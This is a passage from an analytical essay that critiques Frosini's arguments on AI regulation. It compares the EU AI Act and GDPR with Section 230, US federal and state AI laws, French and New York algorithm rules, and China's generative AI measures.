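The objection is overstated for most rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already allowed legislators to limit privacy or free expression where necessary and proportionate, so rights were weighed against other interests before the AI Act. Frosini also wants a law that balances interests. The Act does not replace the Charter, and a person harmed by a system that met every requirement can still go to court. The objection is stronger for human dignity, which the Charter calls inviolable.

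It is also stronger on who does the weighing. Under the Act, the company that wants to sell the system often does this, following technical standards that industry helped to write. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Simoncini counts this duty among the Act's strengths, although he accepts that it may burden small firms. Toscano expects the assessment to become a formality because the organisation under scrutiny carries it out. The outcome will depend largely on whether the supervisory authorities read the assessments and reject bad ones.

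### The GDPR and AI

Frosini thinks the GDPR does not suit AI because of several mismatches, which the AI Act proposal would have left in place. The European Commission's *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, a set of slides for an expert group, describes the new rules as complementing the GDPR and leaving it intact.

Frosini's first example of a regulatory gap is anonymous data, which AI uses widely but the GDPR does not protect, because it covers only data about identifiable people. The gap is narrower than he suggests, since data still counts as personal if someone could reasonably trace it back to an individual. But a company can still learn from anonymous records that residents of a certain district repay loans late, and then treat all of them worse. The AI Act partly fills the gap, because its rules on training data for high-risk systems also apply to anonymous data.

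The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, relevant and limited to what is necessary. Frosini says this is harder to achieve in AI, where the rule is "garbage in, garbage out", but that rule is a reason for strict quality requirements. AI conflicts instead with the requirement to collect no more data than necessary, because AI systems often improve with more data.

Simoncini considers Article 10, on data quality, one of the AI Act's most important and potentially revolutionary rules, though he notes that industry doubts whether anyone can guarantee complete and error-free data. Legislators partly addressed this concern by softening the proposal's requirement that data sets be "free of errors and complete", which the final Act imposes only "to the best extent possible".

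Frosini lists automated decisions as another mismatch between the GDPR and AI, because the GDPR restricts them while AI exists largely to produce them. Three pages earlier, he praised the same restriction as a useful brake. He does not say whether he finds it too strict or too weak.

Frosini's last and best-supported point, taken from Finocchiaro, is that the GDPR's reliance on consent is out of date. This is convincing as a description of daily life but incomplete as a description of the law, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and companies often rely on their "legitimate interests" instead. Casonato agrees that consent has become a fiction, since people accept terms they have not read, and for that reason calls the GDPR a blunt weapon against AI. But he draws the opposite conclusion about the state and would add limits that apply whatever people agree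 to, based on the article of the Italian constitution that forbids business activity harmful to safety, liberty or human dignity.

Frosini suggests an algorithm for policing privacy that would look for data on health, sex life, religion or politics being used without consent, and either block that use or trigger a penalty afterwards. Software that flags medical records leaving a hospital's network would be a modest but useful version of this.

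In the full version, the algorithm would have to read everyone's data to find sensitive data, so it would itself be a large surveillance system that someone would have to control. It would also depend on consent, which Frosini has just called outdated. It would block legitimate uses, such as doctors using an unconscious patient's records, which the GDPR allows without consent. Blocking a data operation before any harm occurs is also protection in advance, which Simoncini asked for and Frosini thought constitutional democracies could manage without.

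## Europe compared with the United States and China

Frosini compares Europe with other jurisdictions only briefly. At the end of the 2023 essay, he criticises the EU for regulating digital platforms with a flood of detailed rules and adds that the United States made the opposite choice. He does not describe any American policy on AI. The only federal statute he contrasts with the European rules is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which concerns online speech.

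### Section 230

In discussing disinformation, Frosini contrasts Section 230, the US law on platforms' liability for what their users post, with European plans to impose duties of diligence on large platforms. He says the law has a liberal flavour and frees platforms from any liability for users' content. This overstates the protection, because Congress kept exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, and added one for sex trafficking in 2018.

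Like Section 230 in the United States, EU law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but with more conditions. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, a platform is not liable for an illegal post it does not know about, provided it acts promptly once it finds out. Governments may not require platforms to monitor everything their users write. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, which Section 230 does not require.

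Section 230 is also an odd example for a follower of Leoni, who wanted judges rather than majorities to develop the law. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 largely to overturn that ruling, and gave online services a protection that newspapers lack. The law may still be good for free speech, but it probably does little for AI companies, because it covers only information that someone else provided, and a chatbot composes its own answers.

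### France and New York City

Frosini accepts that legislators may limit the use of algorithms as long as they do not stifle them. Frosini cites France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 and New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 as existing examples of such limits, but does not describe either law.

French public offices must tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and, on request, explain the main rules it applied. The law states this duty briefly, but a decree specifies what the explanation must contain, including the data used and the weight given to each factor. In 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel added that an office may not base a decision solely on software that changes its own rules beyond the office's control.

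The New York example is wrong because Local Law 49 only set up a task force to make recommendations about the city's algorithms. The city regulated some private algorithms three years later, in Local Law 144 of 2021. Employers who use certain hiring software must commission a yearly audit for bias, publish a summary and notify applicants.

Compliance with that law looks poor. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The law's open terms gave companies the discretion that Frosini worries such terms give the state.

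### American law since 2023

US federal policy on AI has changed direction since Frosini wrote. In *L'approccio regolatorio dell'Unione europea in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Contaldi (2026) compares President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 with European law and finds their principles fairly similar. The order called for safe systems and for the protection of workers, consumers, civil rights and privacy. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his Executive Order 14179 of 23 January made American leadership in AI the goal. The "opposite" choice that Frosini admired therefore describes federal policy in 2025 better than it describes policy in the year he published the second essay.

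Trump then targeted state regulation with Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, which excludes states with burdensome AI laws from some federal broadband funding and creates a task force to challenge such laws in court. Contaldi describes the policy as total deregulation. That may be the aim, but a president cannot override a state's statute without Congress or the courts.

US states have continued to legislate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also provides for work on a public computing cluster, which is a promotional rule in Frosini's sense. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500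 million, give them 72 hours to report an incident and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, seven months after Trump's order. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, had listed the United States among countries that give private companies only guidelines, but that description no longer fits the whole country.

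These three laws are much narrower than the AI Act. They cover the most powerful models and the most serious dangers, and each developer writes its own safety framework. This is closer to the co-regulation Frosini recommends, although the states enforce it with fines.

Colorado went further towards the European approach in May 2024 with a law against algorithmic discrimination in high-risk systems. Its legislature postponed the law in August 2025, and Trump's December order cited it as an example of what states should not do. The order suggests that such a law could force AI models to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently, an argument that Contaldi finds disturbing.

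The United States has moved from self-regulation to fragmented regulation, a change summed up in the title of one Italian study, *Dalla "self-regulation" alla frammentata regolamentazione dei sistemi di intelligenza artificiale*. A developer that has a serious incident must now track different deadlines in different states. The EU chose a single regulation partly to avoid this problem, and one long law can be easier to follow than several short ones that conflict.

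Older American statutes also apply to AI, and they support Frosini's argument better than Section 230 does. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed a claim against Workday, a maker of recruitment software, to proceed as a nationwide collective action. The job applicants allege under a 1967 age discrimination statute that the software screens out people over forty. The judge did not need a new law to hear the case, but any remedy will come late, as it did for the Italian teachers. The lead plaintiff had been applying for jobs through Workday's system since 2017.

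### Liberalism and the new statism

Frosini interprets the comparison politically. In both essays he writes that favouring AI and its benefits expresses a renewed liberalism, which puts the freedom to progress first. He attributes the demand for pervasive, detailed regulation to a new statism aimed at establishing state sovereignty over the digital sphere. In 2022 he says he is only touching on the idea. In 2023 he makes the claim twice, once about AI and once about platforms, but doesn't develop it or name anyone who holds the statist view.

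More regulation often goes with a more powerful state, but some rules restrict the state, such as the AI Act's limits on police use of facial recognition. The claim wrongly assumes that more regulation always means a more powerful state.

A government can regulate companies lightly while expanding its own role. In *Cose europee?*, Amato (2025), a retired professor of legal philosophy at Catania, argues that Trump wants to strengthen the state through technology, from military innovation to new instruments of social control. In return, technology companies receive public investment in data centres and favourable energy supplies. A consistent liberal would have reason to object to this programme.

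Not all Italian liberals share Frosini's view. In 2026 the Centro Einaudi, a research centre in Turin with a liberal tradition, published an essay by Gabriele Giacomini and Anna Grimaldi whose title describes regulating the digital sphere without harming liberty as both possible and a duty.

Scholars who defend European digital sovereignty agree with Frosini that the EU is seeking public authority over the digital sphere, but they think somebody will exercise authority there in any case. Patroni Griffi (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, argues that constitutions exist to limit private as well as public power, and that if public law retreats, private companies will exercise digital sovereignty "as a substantially absolute power". Faini (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale e sovranità digitale*, describes how large platforms exercise that power. They write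 the rules for their users, apply them, and judge violations by suspending accounts. A constitution would divide those functions among separate institutions.

"Absolute" is an exaggeration, since platforms cannot imprison anyone and must obey the courts. But a shopkeeper who loses an account on the only marketplace that customers use may be hurt more than by an ordinary fine and have fewer ways to appeal. Frosini accepts some public rules against this kind of power. In 2023 he welcomed the right to be forgotten, which lets people have old information about themselves removed from search results, and called the GDPR's article on it a significant affirmation. Patroni Griffi cites the law on this right, beginning with the EU Court of Justice's *Google Spain* ruling of 2014, as a model of European sovereignty.

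The defenders also have doubts about the European approach, many of which Frosini could share. Faini concedes that fines and compliance costs may discourage companies from innovating in Europe, and that it is not yet clear whether the AI Act can influence other countries as the GDPR did. Patroni Griffi thinks the rules could be simplified and that real sovereignty depends first on European companies, skills and infrastructure.

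Amato is more sceptical about whether the AI Act can work. He counted at least ninety uses of "should" in its recitals and suspects that even the drafters did not believe it would be fully applied. That inference is wrong. EU drafters use "should" in recitals because recitals impose no duties. Amato nonetheless defends the Act for asserting the primacy of regulation over a supposedly self-governing technology. He thereby answers Frosini on principle, but the same argument would justify a shorter law equally well.

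### China's rules on generative AI

Frosini mentions China only in passing in his essays. He lists it with Canada, Japan and Finland among countries that have had national AI strategies since 2017, but he does not discuss its law. Chinese law is still a useful test of the link he draws between detailed regulation and statism.

The main Chinese rules on chatbots and image generators are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which have been in force since August 2023 and have only 24 articles. They encourage innovation and exempt research that developers do not offer to the public. Faini notes that they also require generated content to respect "core socialist values" and forbid anything that could undermine state power or social stability.

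These measures are similar in form to much of what Frosini recommends, since they are short, partly promotional and, as the name indicates, provisional. But their broad terms also give officials great power over what a chatbot may say. Frosini could reply that he recommends general norms only where independent courts can control how officials use them, since he relies on the safeguards of liberal democracies. That is fair, but it means that liberty depends more on the courts than on the length of the law, and the same courts also supervise the EU's detailed regulation.

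China also uses detailed rules. Since September 2025, providers there have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about suspected AI content. The AI Act also requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. China and the EU have very different political systems but use much the same technique, so labelling alone is weak evidence of how statist a system is.

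### Dominant platforms and the effects of the GDPR

Frosini is also concerned about private power. In 2023 he attributed 77% of social media traffic on mobile devices to Facebook and its subsidiaries, and 74% of the e-book market to Amazon. He calls these companies and Google monopolies in classical economic terms. Shares of that size are better evidence of dominance than of strict monopoly. His concern extends beyond prices to the influence these companies could have on the market for ideas, and he quotes Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, on the danger that great private powers pose to a free people.

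This brings Frosini close to Patroni Griffi, except that Frosini's remedy is more competition. He complains that the competition authorities have spoken up only weakly, and he wants new companies to be able to enter the market without being crushed by the large ones. That also requires public power. The EU's main attempt is the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to let users move their data elsewhere and forbids them to favour their own services. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Frosini cites this law as an example of overlong European regulation and does not say what he would use instead.

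Ordinary competition law is slow. The Commission began investigating Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010 and fined the company 2.42 billion euros in 2017. The EU's General Court upheld most of that decision in 2021, and Frosini cites its judgment for describing Google as "superdominant". The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in 2024, fourteen years after the investigation began.

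Frosini has since contributed a chapter on internet freedom to *Le sfide delle politiche digitali in Europa* (Sileoni and Stagnaro, 2024), a book critical of European digital regulation. The book, published by the Bruno Leoni Institute's publishing house, includes thanks to Meta, Facebook's owner, for its support. One of the companies whose dominance worries Frosini therefore helped to pay for the book, though this does not make his arguments wrong.

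Frosini's claim that the GDPR helps the digital giants comes from Ramge and Mayer-Schönberger, and later research partly supports it. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. One week after it began to apply, sites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The increase came mainly from Google and Facebook gaining relative share.

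By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, although an effect remained among advertising suppliers. The researchers counted connections between websites and suppliers, which do not necessarily match revenue. Their results support the claim that the GDPR gave the largest companies a relative advantage, but for most services the advantage was temporary.

A second study suggests a larger effect on small developers. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared may have misused personal data, in which case the law was working as intended. The fall in new apps is harder to defend, because some of the apps that were never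 built would probably have been useful.

Frosini complained specifically about the cost of compliance for small European companies, which neither study measures. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, reports a perception that the compliance burden is excessive, especially for small companies and start-ups, and a fear that the AI Act will repeat it.

It is reasonable to fear that the AI Act will favour large companies. An employer choosing recruitment software will want a supplier that can prove it complies with the Act, and a large company can spread the cost of that proof over many customers. New York spares small developers by setting a revenue threshold. The EU cannot simply copy this for high-risk systems, because a company with ten employees can sell software that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants. Instead, it offers small companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum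 fines. Because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk duties, nobody can yet measure whether these concessions are enough.
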